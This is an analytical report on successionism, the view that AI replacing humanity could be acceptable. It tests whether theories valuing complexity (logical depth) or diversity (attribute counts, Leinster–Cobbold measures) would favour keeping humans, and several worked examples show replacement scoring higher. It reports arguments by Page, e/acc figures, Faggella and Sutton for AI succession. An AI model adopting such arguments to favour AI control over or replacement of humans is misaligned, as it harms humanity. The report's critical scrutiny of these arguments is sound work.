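# Would valuing complexity and diversity give a reason to keep humans alongside AI successors?

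## What does the question ask, and whose values does it concern?

Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity, in control or altogether, could be acceptable or good. *Alignment and succession*, an essay hostile to the view that first appeared on the blog No Set Gauge, credits the name to the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Successionists disagree about much, including whether any humans would remain. Many of them start from the premise that some general property, usually complexity, intelligence or consciousness, makes the world worth having, and that humans matter because they happen to have it. On this view, a machine with more of that property would have a better claim to the future than humans.

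This report focuses on complexity because raw complexity is a poor thing to maximise, which pushes its defenders towards diversity. They may add a reward for variety, either among kinds of being or among conscious experiences. This seems to give humans some protection, since a world of humans and AIs contains a kind of creature that a world of AIs alone lacks. But engineers might build so many different digital minds (minds that run on computing hardware, whether or not they are conscious) that humans would add little to the total variety. It is therefore an open question whether valuing both complexity and diversity favours keeping humans beside more capable AI, or whether a more varied population of machines would score higher without them.

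### Who holds the view

In the best-known quarrel over the idea, in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism". Page thought people should let digital minds take over, and Musk did not. By using the word, which is modelled on "racism", Page implied that Musk's preference for his own species was a prejudice. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) treats the episode as an early sign of a view that has since become more common among technologists.

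Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, gave that view a slogan and an argument from physics. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces its public launch to a May 2022 tweet by the pseudonymous Beff Jezos, whom Vox identifies as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy, and that living things do this well and intelligent ones do it better. They conclude that futures with larger and smarter civilisations are more likely. Since minds must leave biology behind to reach the stars, they add, people should help them do so. This last step is weak because it infers what people ought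 to do from what the universe tends to do. One reader replied with the case of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil.

Some people in the movement do not accept human extinction. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls it a smear to suggest that the movement does, and reports that Verdon does not expect a murderous AI because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That reason has much less force against an AI that replaces humans with conscious machines than against one that leaves the world empty.

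Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done more than most to put the position into words. He uses the phrase "worthy successor", which is also the name of a series on his podcast The Trajectory about "posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". At a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, which Vox attended, he warned against questions that would "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, though perhaps not the best torch available.

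Faggella uses the word "potentia", Latin for power or capacity, for what ultimately matters. *Alignment and succession* treats the word as a dodge, a new name that lets him avoid the embarrassments of the old ones. A reader of the essay who is friendlier to Faggella takes "potentia" to mean a "complexification of life that respects the underlying individuality of humans", though he claims to speak only for his own reading of Faggella. The two readings differ greatly, because the second makes respect for existing humans part of the value from the start, without needing a diversity bonus.

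Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* relays an interview in which Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, was asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. He answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA".

It is hard to tell how many people agree. *Alignment and succession* says successionists are few but growing in influence, while *Why I am not a successionist* says a large fraction of the AI safety community is willing to see a sufficiently aligned AI replace humanity. Both claims are impressions. Vox found staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the symposium, but attending does not imply endorsing its theme, and some attendees preferred to call themselves transhumanists, who want to keep some upgraded version of humanity going.

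### Losing control, dying out, and what counts as survival

*Alignment and succession* distinguishes two losses that the word "replace" can refer to. "Control successionism" is the view that human judgement should not steer the future. Its mild form proposes changes to institutions, since an incorruptible AI might make new forms of government possible, and the essayist finds this reasonable. Its strong form denies humans the final say even over their own lives. "Experiential successionism" concerns who has experiences. It holds that a universe with no humans or other organic life, only AIs, could have moral worth and could be better than a more human future.

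Losing control of the future and dying out are separate losses, and either could happen without the other. Forethought, in a defence of handing control to AIs that pursue the good, suggests a deal in which current values govern nearby space while distant regions go to producing as much value as possible. Humans would give up most of the universe but stay alive. One commenter on *Alignment and succession* imagines people who come to admire a future AI so much that they let it continue as their descendant and have no children. If everyone did that, humanity would die out by its own choice. The current political argument is mostly about control. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi attacks the idea of planning to let AIs take charge, but he thinks every plan on offer that avoids this is at least as doomed, except not building superintelligent AI. For a theory that values complexity or diversity,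 though, the first question is who is alive.

"Preserving humanity" has at least four meanings, and successionists can sincerely promise one while their listeners hear another.

- **A record.** Text, images, genomes and histories survive, and no human does. An AI company researcher at the New York symposium told Vox he could accept human extinction because human text had gone into training the AIs, so that in some sense the human spirit would live on.
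- **Humanlike minds.** Digital minds survive that think and feel much as people do. The clearest case is an emulation, a digital mind that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain. Transhumanists who hope for mind uploading have this in view.
- **A living population.** Biological humans go on being born, perhaps under the care and government of AIs.
- **A self-governing population.** Living humans also decide their own affairs, at least within some territory. The territorial attitude that *Alignment and succession* recommends, in which people take ownership of their slice of the universe without having to justify it, asks for this much.

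An outcome with digital minds and no living biological humans is a *replacement*, no matter how good its archives are or how many emulations it runs. If a living human population remains alongside the digital minds, the outcome is *coexistence*, whether or not the humans govern themselves. "Keeping humans", without qualification, means keeping a living population.

Some critics care more about how the change happens than about which of these survives. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that humans may gradually become something else, as some ancestral ape became human. It rejects a different story, in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas grow clever and kind, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Both histories could end in equally admirable populations, so a theory based only on the final population cannot distinguish them.

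### Why complexity appeals, and why the simple measures fail

A theory of that sort, which ranks outcomes as better or worse, is called an axiology. It does not by itself settle what anyone may do to bring an outcome about. On a *complexity axiology*, an outcome is better the more complexity of some defined sort it contains.

The appeal of valuing complexity is easiest to see from Page's side of the quarrel with Musk. If species membership is as arbitrary a ground of value as race or sex, something else must explain why humans matter, and it should be something a non-human could have. Human brains and societies are extraordinarily complicated, and so is nearly everything people care about. *Alignment and succession* describes people in the technology industry as reasoning from this that other sorts of complexity exist besides the human sort, and that a broad-minded person should value those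 too. The essayist thinks this overextends the expanding moral circle, the process by which concern spread to women, to other races and to animals.

However, even if everything valuable is complex, it doesn't follow that everything complex is valuable. Vox's reporter also rejects the starting point, arguing that value is always value *to* someone and that humans are valuable to humans. This argument may do little to persuade a convinced opponent. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* feels no more attachment to a human civilisation 10,000 years from now than to an AI one, and counts neither as "us".

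The more immediate problem is finding a good definition. *Alignment and succession* considers three quick candidates, and something nobody wants scores highest under each.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, once the object has been written as a string of digits. A million zeros score very low, since a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses score about as high as a string of that length can, because they almost never contain a pattern that would allow a shorter program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than n, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be compressed by more than ten bits. A disk full of static therefore scores higher than an equally large disk full of human literature, which can be compressed because it has grammar and repetition.

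Entropy is no better a measure of complexity. It is, roughly, the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same at large scale. Of the ways to divide 100 molecules between the two halves of a box, only one puts them all in the left half, whereas about 10²⁹ put fifty in each half, so an evenly spread gas has far more entropy than one bunched on the left. A living body keeps its molecules in very particular places, so it has less entropy than the same atoms dispersed as a cloud.

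Negentropy is the shortfall of entropy from its maximum, so ranking states by negentropy reverses the entropy ranking and favors order. But matter is most ordered in a perfect crystal at absolute zero, which has only one possible arrangement and therefore zero entropy. No mind could run in such a crystal, because thinking requires change.

The essayist argues that "intelligence" looks safer only because nobody can define it mathematically, and that a definition would probably expose an equally silly maximum. That is a reasonable guess, but the failure of these measures is a problem only for successionists who want a formula. The commenter who imagined an admired AI as a descendant agrees that anyone whose mathematics favours a gas cloud should distrust the mathematics, but says his imagined parent isn't maximising anything. The parent prefers a particular AI because they find it compassionate,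 intelligent and poetic.

### The repairs, and the outcomes to compare

Someone who wants a formula can look for a better measure of complexity. One candidate is logical depth, the computing time that the shortest program, or one nearly as short, needs to produce an object. It is low for both repetitive and random strings. Other fixes change which things are valuable under the theory.

One repair is to reward different *kinds*, where a kind is a class of beings counted as one item, such as a species or a design of mind. Another is to reward varied conscious experience, as the Saturation View does by giving less weight to further lives that closely resemble existing ones. The first rule would rank a thousand designs of robot with no inner life above a single species with a very wide range of experiences, while the second would favor the species and give the robots no credit. A third repair,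 which philosophers call satisficing, keeps the measure unchanged but requires only an outcome that is good enough, instead of the best available.

Variety is a promising thing to add because people on both sides already say they want it. In *Alignment and succession* an imaginary visitor defends real forests against a salesman of plastic ones, and variety is among the first reasons he gives. The commenter friendly to Faggella agrees with the essayist in wanting diversity in the world. Another, who thinks it wrong to rule out every form of successionism, describes an engineered "superforest" with climbable redwood-sized trees, peaches, fireflies and no mosquitoes, and says he would not want it everywhere, because there is value in variety. (Comments under one essay are thin evidence about a movement, but the e/acc founders say something similar in print.)

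Their idea may not help humans much. The superforest's designer adds that he would happily replace many lower-quality forests with it. He loves variety, so he would not want a single forest to cover the Earth, but this does not guarantee that any particular old forest would be kept.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord value variety for another reason, as a means. They cite Fisher's theorem from population genetics, on which a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness, and conclude that "maintaining variance is key to maintaining adaptability". But selection uses up variety, as a small example shows. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of two types, whose members leave one and three offspring each. Average fitness is 2 and the variance is 1. After one generation, the slower type is a quarter of the population and the average has risen to 2.5; with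 identical types it would not have risen. The slower type falls to a tenth of the population after two generations and to one in twenty-eight after three. If humans are the slower type, their value on this argument is as raw material for a process that removes them, so a successionist who means to protect them through diversity has to value diversity for its own sake.

The comparison then involves three outcomes: a *uniform digital population*, with many copies of one design of mind and no humans; a *varied digital population*, with many designs and no humans; and a *varied digital population with humans*, the only case of coexistence. Suppose "many designs" means ten, and score each outcome by counting kinds of mind. The scores are 1, 10 and 11. The uniform population scores far below the other two, and including humans appears to add one point to the varied population's score. But the example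 assumes that keeping humans uses no resources that could support other minds. If the land, energy and attention that sustain a human population could sustain an eleventh digital design instead, the population without humans also scores 11, and the count gives no reason to prefer either.

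## Does valuing organised complexity protect humans?

Counting kinds gives the whole human population the same weight as one more model of robot. This is crude if complexity is what matters, since some kinds presumably contain much more of it than others. Logical depth offers a way to weigh them, and Vidal and Delahaye build a moral theory on it in their 2019 chapter *Universal Ethics*. They equate organised complexity with logical depth and treat it as good in itself. They intend the theory for any agent that can value things, including robots and extraterrestrials, and they think it explains why killing people is wrong. Their theory is therefore a good test of whether a better measure of complexity is enough to protect humans without a separate bonus for diversity.

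### Logical depth and the slow growth law

Charles Bennett, a researcher at IBM, devised logical depth to capture what living things, books and fossils have in common, which is internal evidence of a long and eventful history. Vidal and Delahaye use the simplest version, which counts only the running time of the shortest program. They give the first million digits of π as an example of a deep object, since a short program can produce them but has to work for them. (Bennett is more careful about the digits of π, because nobody has proved that no quick short program exists.)

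Relying on a single shortest program is risky. If it ran for a billion steps, and another program one bit longer finished in ten, it would be odd to call the object deep. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, therefore considers every program that produces the object. He weights each program by the chance of producing it by typing zeros and ones at random, so each extra bit halves the weight. An object is *t deep with b bits of confidence* if the programs that finish within t steps have less than 1/2ᵇ of the total weight. If b is 10, those programs have less than 1/1,024 of the weight, so a quick origin for the object is very implausible.

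According to Bennett's slow growth law, a fast, simple process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, except by very unlikely luck. If one did, a program could make the shallow object quickly, run the process on it, and so produce the second object quickly, which would mean that the second object was shallow too. Bennett illustrates the law with a bottle of sterile broth. The bottle won't fill with bacteria overnight by itself, but it will if someone adds a single bacterium, because that bacterium already contains nearly all the depth that the full bottle will have.

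Vidal and Delahaye conclude that organised complexity needs a long time to mature. But the billions of years evolution took to produce humans may not be a reason to be careful with them, because Bennett's slow growth law concerns computing steps, not years. Bennett points out that an old rock's isotopes can prove its age, yet the rock is still shallow because a computer could quickly reproduce its uneventful history. The law also allows deep things to be made quickly from other deep things, as when one bacterium multiplies into many. People who build digital minds start from human language, science and engineering, so their machines may be about as deep as humans from the beginning.

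### What the theory protects, and what it lets go

Vidal and Delahaye draw three imperatives from the measure: to preserve organised complexity, to augment it, and to promote it recursively. Recursive promotion covers anything that helps to preserve or augment complexity, however indirectly. A composer augments complexity by writing a piece, a recording helps to preserve the piece, a library preserves the recording, and a government helps by raising taxes for libraries. Even a library's security system has value on this view, although it isn't very complex itself.

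Humans benefit from the duty to preserve organised complexity. Each person results from a unique combination of genes, learning and experience, and Vidal and Delahaye infer that each has a very high logical depth, though nobody can measure it precisely. Killing someone destroys that structure, and injuring someone damages it. Members of an endangered species deserve extra care because nobody could recover the complexity they carry if the species died out. If AI reduced humanity to a small remnant, this argument would give each survivor more protection than it gives a person today.

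Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, had already proposed logical depth as a measure of good, partly because it explains why it is so bad to destroy the last copy of a book or the last member of a species. The difficulty he saw was that two copies of a good book are worth scarcely more than one, while most people would like to think that two happy lives are worth much more than one. He answered that people's experiences barely overlap, so no person is a copy of another. When someone in the audience asked why the same wouldn't hold for every tree, he guessed that individuality fades somewhere between humans and bacteria. The guess is reasonable, but a mind much richer than ours might draw the line above humans.

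Strictly applied, the theory also ranks people. Vidal and Delahaye admit that it would at first sight value a genius above an average person. They avoid this result by appealing to the social and political trouble that unequal rights would cause, and to what is most compatible with democracy. This argument protects humans from one another, but it would protect them from more complex AIs only if treating humans as inferior caused the AIs similar trouble. Powerful AIs might have little to fear from such trouble.

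Some of the chapter's practical advice is less favourable to humans. Vidal and Delahaye allow that losing an old structure matters less if something else performs its function. "Nobody misses vacuum tube computers", they write, because modern computers can carry out the same operations. If digital minds could do everything that humans do, the same reasoning would apply to humans. A defender might reply that computers, unlike people, exist to serve a purpose. However, this reply is hard to reconcile with a theory in which people, symphonies and microprocessors all have the same kind of value.

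Vidal and Delahaye also hold that erasing one copy of something does little harm while many others remain. This view doesn't threaten people if Bennett is right that their experiences barely overlap, but if he is wrong, it gives little reason to protect most of a large population.

A more worrying example is data that become easy to rebuild. Nineteenth-century mathematicians published large tables of prime numbers, which were worth keeping at the time. Computers can now generate primes so quickly that storing the tables wastes space, and Vidal and Delahaye accept that it is now right to delete them. Yet the depth of a table of primes never changed. Better algorithms may show that it was shallower than people had thought, but a faster machine takes the same steps in less time. The advice to delete therefore depends on the time and effort that rebuilding takes in practice, which fall as computing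 power grows. A civilisation of AIs advanced enough to replace humans might also find humans easy to rebuild.

Vidal and Delahaye add that spare copies and intermediate results sometimes help people create new things, so the best choice may be to destroy nothing. But when discussing what to do with a murderer, they say that preserving complexity may sometimes matter less than augmenting or promoting it. They would even prefer a totalitarian society to a democracy if it were better at preserving and creating complexity, although they think democracies do this better. By the same test, the case for keeping humans depends on what they produce.

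In *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, a preprint responding to the theory, Zenil (2018) concludes that humans can go on trying to raise logical depth as long as nothing else does it more efficiently, but that once something does, they "may become irrelevant". Vidal and Delahaye offer Bitcoin's transaction record as an example of great depth, but Zenil objects that the computers behind it use electricity for no evident benefit. Successors who cared only about depth might fill the world with such calculations and have no more use for varied digital minds than for humans.

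### Five ways of adding up depth

To compare whole populations, the theory needs a way of combining the depths of their parts. Vidal and Delahaye divide the world into components C₁, C₂, … Cₙ, which could be people, countries or galaxies, and write LD for logical depth. They list five quantities that someone might try to maximise, and decline to choose among them:

- **The whole:** LD(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ), the depth of all the components taken together as one object.
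- **The sum:** LD(C₁) + LD(C₂) + … + LD(Cₙ).
- **The minimum:** the depth of the shallowest component, which they call the egalitarian conception.
- **The maximum:** the depth of the deepest component, the elitist conception.
- **The product:** LD(C₁) × LD(C₂) × … × LD(Cₙ), which they describe as a compromise between the egalitarian and elitist goals.

Suppose the components are kinds of mind. Humans have a depth of 2, two digital kinds have a depth of 10 each, and the resources that sustain humans could instead sustain a new digital kind with a depth of 5. The depth of the whole also depends on how much the kinds have in common, but the other four goals can be assessed from these numbers alone. The last column assumes that sustaining humans takes no resources, so a planner can have both humans and the new kind.

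| Goal | Humans kept (2, 10, 10) | Replacement (10, 10, 5) | Humans kept at no cost (2, 10, 10, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 22 | 25 | 27 |
| Minimum | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Product | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |

When humans compete with the new kind for resources, replacing humans scores higher than keeping them on the sum, the minimum and the product, and the same on the maximum. Any depth above 2 for the new kind would give the same result.

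If keeping humans uses no resources, it raises both the sum and the product of the scores. It doesn't change the maximum, which depends only on the deepest kind. But removing humans raises the minimum from 2 to 5, so a planner who wanted the highest minimum would remove them. This is a strange result for an egalitarian goal, which is meant to direct help to whatever has least. It arises because Vidal and Delahaye state their goals for a fixed list of components, whereas a planner who can change the list can raise the lowest score by removing whoever has it.

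The product's support for humans also depends on the unit of depth. Including humans doubles the product in the example because they have a depth of 2. If the planner measured depth in units four times as large, humans would have a depth of 0.5, and including them would halve the product. The choice of units doesn't affect which product is larger when both outcomes contain the same number of kinds, so the first comparison favours replacement in any units. A planner could remove the dependence on units by taking the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n depths, but this is about 5.6 with humans and 7.9 without them, so it favours removing them.

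One fix is to keep extinct kinds on the list with a depth of zero, so that removing humans would reduce both the minimum and the product to zero. But if the list also includes digital kinds that nobody has built, keeping humans instead of building the new kind gives (2, 10, 10, 0), and replacing them gives (0, 10, 10, 5). The minimum and the product are zero in either case. To favour humans, the planner would have to list only the kinds that already exist, which gives those kinds priority for a reason other than their depth.

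None of these four goals rewards variety either. Three copies of one digital mind with a depth of 10 would have a sum of 30, a minimum and maximum of 10, and a product of 1,000, so they would do at least as well as the varied replacement on every goal.

All the depths here are invented, and nobody could supply real ones. Bennett explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) that an enormous calculation could prove that an object is deep, but nothing could prove that one is shallow. Vidal and Delahaye also leave open where an object's history starts. Starting at the origin of life instead of at birth would make humans much deeper, but it would also make their machines deeper, because human history is part of how the machines came about. If the earlier start added 100 to the depth of every kind, the sums in the first comparison would be 322 with humans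 and 325 without them. Replacement would still score higher, but the difference seems too small to justify an extinction.

### The depth of the whole

Only the first of the five goals discounts repetition. Two identical books together have almost the same depth as one, because a program that has produced the first needs only a short instruction to copy it. The same is true of the bacteria in Bennett's bottle. This discount is the closest thing in the theory to a reward for diversity, so it might seem to offer the best case for keeping humans.

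However, being different from everything else isn't enough to protect humans, because a shallow object adds little depth to a far deeper one. Suppose it takes a trillion steps to compute a digital civilisation and a million to compute a human population. A program can compute one and then the other, so the humans add one part in a million to the depth of the whole.

They add even less if the computer can do several things at once. Machta, in *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics*, proposes measuring depth in parallel steps, in each of which a great many processors can work at once. The shorter calculation can then run during the longer one, so the depth of two independent systems together is the depth of the deeper one. On Machta's very rough figures, simulating the Sun takes ten million times as much total work as simulating life on Earth, because the Sun is so massive.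 But the Sun needs only about a million years of simulated history to reach a typical state, whereas life needs about a billion. The parallel depth of the whole solar system is therefore the depth of life on Earth.

If the kinds in the toy case had nothing in common and the steps ran one after another, the whole would have a depth of roughly 22 with humans and 25 under replacement, as with the sum. If the steps ran in parallel, the depth would be 10 either way.

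Humans and their successors would have much in common, though, which reduces what humans add. Bennett once argued that the pull-tab of a beer can was nearly as deep as the civilisation that made the beer, since only a long biological and cultural evolution could plausibly have produced it. When asked about the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, he replied that it was deeper than the pull-tab, "but maybe not much". The palace adds only the history that a society could have lacked and still made beer cans. By the same reasoning, digital minds descended from human culture already contain evidence of much of the human past, so living humans would add only what the existence of those minds doesn't already imply.

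Bennett's claim that people's experiences barely overlap gives a reason to prefer many people to one if the steps of the computation run one after another. Suppose computing human evolution takes 1,000 steps, and computing each of 100 very different lives takes one more. The total is then 1,100 steps for all hundred lives, against 1,001 for a single life. But Machta's measure counts parallel steps, so the hundred lives can be computed at the same time and the total is 1,001 in both cases. His measure therefore gives no reason to prefer a hundred people to one, however different their lives are.

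A defender of coexistence might appeal instead to the relations between humans and AIs, since two logically shallow objects can be deep as a pair. Bennett gives the example of a deep string enciphered with a random key of the same length. The key and the enciphered string each look like noise and are shallow, but anyone with both can quickly recover the deep string. A society of humans and AIs might similarly have depth that neither group has alone. But so might a society of many kinds of AI, and logical depth gives no reason to expect humans to make better partners for AIs than other AIs would.

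### The archive problem

Suppose the successors kept a complete archive of humanity, with every text and genome, and a scan of every living body and brain in as much detail as matters. A short program could then produce a description of the human population from this archive. Living humans would add almost no information or depth, like the second copy of the book. A world with the archive and no people would score nearly as well as a world with the archive and eight billion people. Vidal and Delahaye could not easily dismiss the archive as a mere copy, since they treat backing up data as an example of the duty to preserve.

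No such archive exists, and it is too late to make a complete one of the past. Bennett estimates that the Earth radiates about 10³⁰ bits of information into space per square metre each year, while its rocks capture only about 10²². He also argues that the bombing of Hiroshima destroyed private thoughts and social relationships that nobody could recover, even in principle, from the rubble and the survivors' memories. Someone who values information therefore has a reason to keep people alive at least until a machine has recorded what they remember.

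Someone who values depth has less reason to wait, because fragments can preserve it. Bennett writes in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* that a small piece of a system can contain evidence of the whole system's depth, and that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of a nontrivial history. The AI company researcher could accept human extinction because the AIs were trained on human text, but this theory may require preserving even less than that.

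But no record made today contains the lives that people have yet to live. Bennett calls an object *ambitious* if it would start a computer on a long calculation that eventually ends. Such an object determines the result but contains no evidence that the calculation has been done, and may itself be shallow. A stored brain scan is roughly like this. It might determine much of how a person would go on to think and act, but the thinking and acting haven't happened. If humanity died out and left only its archive, the depth that later generations would have added would never exist. This is a good answer to the archive problem, and it fits the theory because the theory includes a duty to augment complexity.

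The argument that no archive contains humanity's future is a weaker answer to replacement, because no archive contains the future of digital minds either. If digital minds would produce more depth from the same resources, the duty to augment complexity favours them, as Zenil warned. The successors might also run the stored scans as emulations and obtain much of the missing human future without keeping any biological humans.

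Another of Bennett's ideas is more favourable to keeping humans. He calls one object deep *relative to* another if the shortest instructions for producing the first from the second take a long time to run. Today's humans are shallow relative to a complete archive of them. The humans of 2200 may be deep relative to that archive, and to everything else the successors have, if there is no quick way to work out what those people will be like. On this measure, living humans could add something even if the successors had a perfect record of humanity and a much deeper civilisation of their own. But so could any new kind of digital being whose future was equally hard to work out in advance, and a planner who couldn't support both would still have to compare how much each would add.

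## When does a rule that rewards different kinds keep an older kind?

Depth alone gives no reason to prefer humans to an equally unpredictable machine, so someone who wants to keep humans could add a direct reward for difference. The simplest such reward is one point for each kind, so keeping humans alongside ten digital designs raises the score from ten to eleven.

But the score depends on how finely someone divides minds into kinds. Suppose each of the ten designs comes in a hundred versions that differ about as much as successive releases of one program. Counting versions gives 1,000 kinds without humans and 1,001 with them, so releasing one more version would add as much to the score as keeping humanity. A defender of humanity might count every human language community as a kind, which would add about 7,000 points, but this is no less arbitrary.

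Biologists have the same problem with species. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, notes that species boundaries are somewhat arbitrary even for well-studied large mammals, and that zoologists have often changed their classification of Madagascar's lemurs. Counting species also leaves out how common each one is. There are eight species of great ape, but 99.99 per cent of all great apes are humans, so Leinster thinks it is arguably more accurate to say there is effectively one.

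### Counting attributes instead of kinds

The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe offered a way round the first difficulty in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002). They give a weight to each attribute, such as having language or laying eggs. The diversity of a population is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its kinds has. Each attribute counts once, however many kinds share it, so adding a kind raises diversity by the weight of the attributes that nothing else in the population has. A new version of an old program therefore adds nothing unless it has a new attribute.

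Suppose humans and two digital kinds, A and B, all have language, which has a weight of 10. A and B can both copy themselves exactly (4). Only A can merge its memories with another mind's (5), and only B can sense magnetic fields (5). Only humans grow up from infancy (4) and have bodies of flesh (2). A and B together score 24, and adding humans raises the total to 30.

Humans can lose this contribution without changing. If dogs also survive, humans add nothing, because dogs too grow up from infancy and have bodies of flesh. That seems wrong, because dogs don't talk and no other talking creature had a childhood. A defender can repair the list by adding an attribute for the combination, language learned in childhood by a living animal. Nehring and Puppe's framework allows this, since any set of kinds can define an attribute. It even allows "being human" as an attribute, with any weight. If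 each kind has its own attribute with a weight of 1, and no other attribute has any weight, the measure is the simple count of kinds again.

Removing humans would never in itself increase attribute diversity, because a kind's contribution can be zero but not negative. But the measure can favour replacing humans when resources are limited. If the resources that support them could instead support a third digital kind with new attributes worth 7, replacement would score 31 and coexistence 30. The economist Martin Weitzman's criterion also accounts for what each option costs. Another problem with the measure is how it treats duplicates. If humans and their emulations shared every attribute that carries weight, each would add nothing while the other existed, even though losing both would be a serious loss.

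### Shares and similarities

A kind either has an attribute or doesn't, but it can resemble another kind more or less closely. In 2012, Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a family of measures based on how closely kinds resemble each other and how common each kind is.

Their measures need two sets of numbers. One is the list of shares p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the fraction of the population that belongs to each kind. The shares add up to 1. The other is a table Z, the similarity matrix, whose entry Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between kinds i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. From these Leinster calculates how *ordinary* each kind is, meaning the similarity one would expect between a member of that kind and a member of the population picked at random:

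(Zp)ᵢ = Zᵢ₁p₁ + Zᵢ₂p₂ + … + Zᵢₙpₙ

A kind is ordinary if it is common, or if it closely resembles something common. Diversity is one divided by the average ordinariness of the population's members. There are many sorts of average, and a number q, the *order*, selects one:

D = [p₁(Zp)₁^(q−1) + p₂(Zp)₂^(q−1) + … + pₙ(Zp)ₙ^(q−1)]^(1/(1−q))

The sum covers only the kinds that are present. The formula is undefined at q = 1, so diversity there is the limit as q approaches 1. At q = 2, diversity is simply one divided by the expected similarity of two members picked at random. If a population has five equally common kinds with nothing in common, two random members have a one-in-five chance of being the same kind, so the diversity is 5. Any population with a diversity of 5 is as varied as this one.

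These measures largely solve the problem of where to draw the lines between kinds. Leinster imagines a community of three totally dissimilar species with shares of 10, 30 and 60 per cent. Biologists then reclassify the most common species as two species of equal size. If they treat the two as totally dissimilar, the diversity of order infinity, which depends only on the most ordinary kind, doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. If they give the two a similarity of 0.9, it rises only to 1.75. At order 2, one can measure diversity without defining kinds, by picking pairs of individuals at random and averaging their similarities.

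The higher the order q, the less weight rare kinds get relative to common ones. At q = 0, if different kinds have nothing in common, the formula counts them. Leinster and Roff (2019), in *The maximum entropy of a metric space*, compare two communities whose species have nothing in common. One has two equally common species, and the other has three, with shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent. The community of three is more diverse for q below 0.853 and less diverse for any higher q. If the two equal species were digital kinds, and the three were a dominant digital kind, a minor one and humans, the choice of q would decide whether replacement or coexistence scored higher.

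A low order protects rare humans only if they resemble no other kind. Suppose humans are one in a thousand of a population, and two digital kinds make up the rest equally. At order 0, humans contribute their share divided by their ordinariness. If they have nothing in common with the digital kinds, they contribute 0.001/0.001, or 1. If they have a similarity of 0.3 to each, their ordinariness is about 0.3 and they contribute about 0.003. Anyone who expects AIs to vastly outnumber humans and to resemble them at all should therefore expect humans to add very little to the population's diversity.

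### Why the most varied population can leave a kind out

A planner who can choose the shares freely doesn't need to settle on a value for the order q. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, prove that for any list of kinds, some set of shares maximises diversity at every order, and the maximum is the same at every order. With those shares, every kind present is equally ordinary, so the orders, which differ only in how they average ordinariness, all give the same result.

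The theorem has two conditions that might fail in this case. First, similarity must be symmetric, so that humans are as similar to an AI as the AI is to humans. Leinster and Meckes give an example of two kinds with a similarity of 0.5 in one direction and 0 in the other, where the greatest possible diversity is 1.6 at order 2 and 1.5 at order infinity. Second, the planner must be free to set each kind's share of the population. A planner choosing between two existing populations would still have to choose the order q.

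More troubling for humans, the mix of species that maximizes diversity can leave some species out entirely. Leinster and Meckes admit that increasing diversity by eliminating a species may sound shocking, but they defend the result with the example of a forest that has one species of oak and ten of pine, all equally common. If an eleventh pine species arrives and becomes as common as the rest, pines dominate the forest even more, so it is reasonable to say that diversity has fallen. Removing that species must therefore raise diversity. For example, if any two pine species have a similarity of 0.9 and the oak has a similarity of zero to each of them, the diversity of order 2 is 1.32 with ten pine species and 1.30 with eleven.

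Leinster and Roff explain that maximising diversity may mean omitting a species if others display all its features "more vividly". Humans would meet this condition if one digital kind reasoned as people do but better, another had a richer emotional life, and so on for every human feature.

### Humans and two digital kinds

A small example shows when this happens. Let the digital kinds A and B have a similarity of 0.2 to each other, and let humans have a similarity of t to each of them. If humans have a share h of the population, and A and B divide the rest equally, the expected similarity of a random pair is

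h² + 2h(1 − h)t + 0.6(1 − h)²

The first term covers pairs of humans, who have a similarity of 1. The second covers pairs of one human and one digital mind. The third covers pairs of digital minds, whose average similarity is 0.6 because they are equally likely to be the same kind (similarity 1) or different kinds (similarity 0.2). The diversity of order 2 is one divided by the sum of these terms, so the planner wants to make the sum as small as possible.

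If t is 0.7, the sum simplifies to 0.6 + 0.2h + 0.2h². The sum rises with the human share h, so diversity is greatest, at 1/0.6 or 1.67, when there are no humans. If humans made up 10 per cent of the population, diversity would fall to 1.61. This is much worse for humans than any result under attribute diversity, because it gives the planner a reason to remove them even if keeping them takes no resources.

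If t is 0.3, the sum is 0.6 − 0.6h + h², which is lowest when h is 0.3. Humans then make up 30 per cent of the population, and diversity is 1.96, compared with 1.67 without them.

| Similarity of humans to A and to B | Best human share | Greatest diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 2.67 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 1.71 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.67 |

The switch comes at 0.6 because A and B each have an ordinariness of 0.6 in a population without humans. Below that value, the first humans to arrive would be less ordinary than the minds already there, and above it they would be more ordinary.

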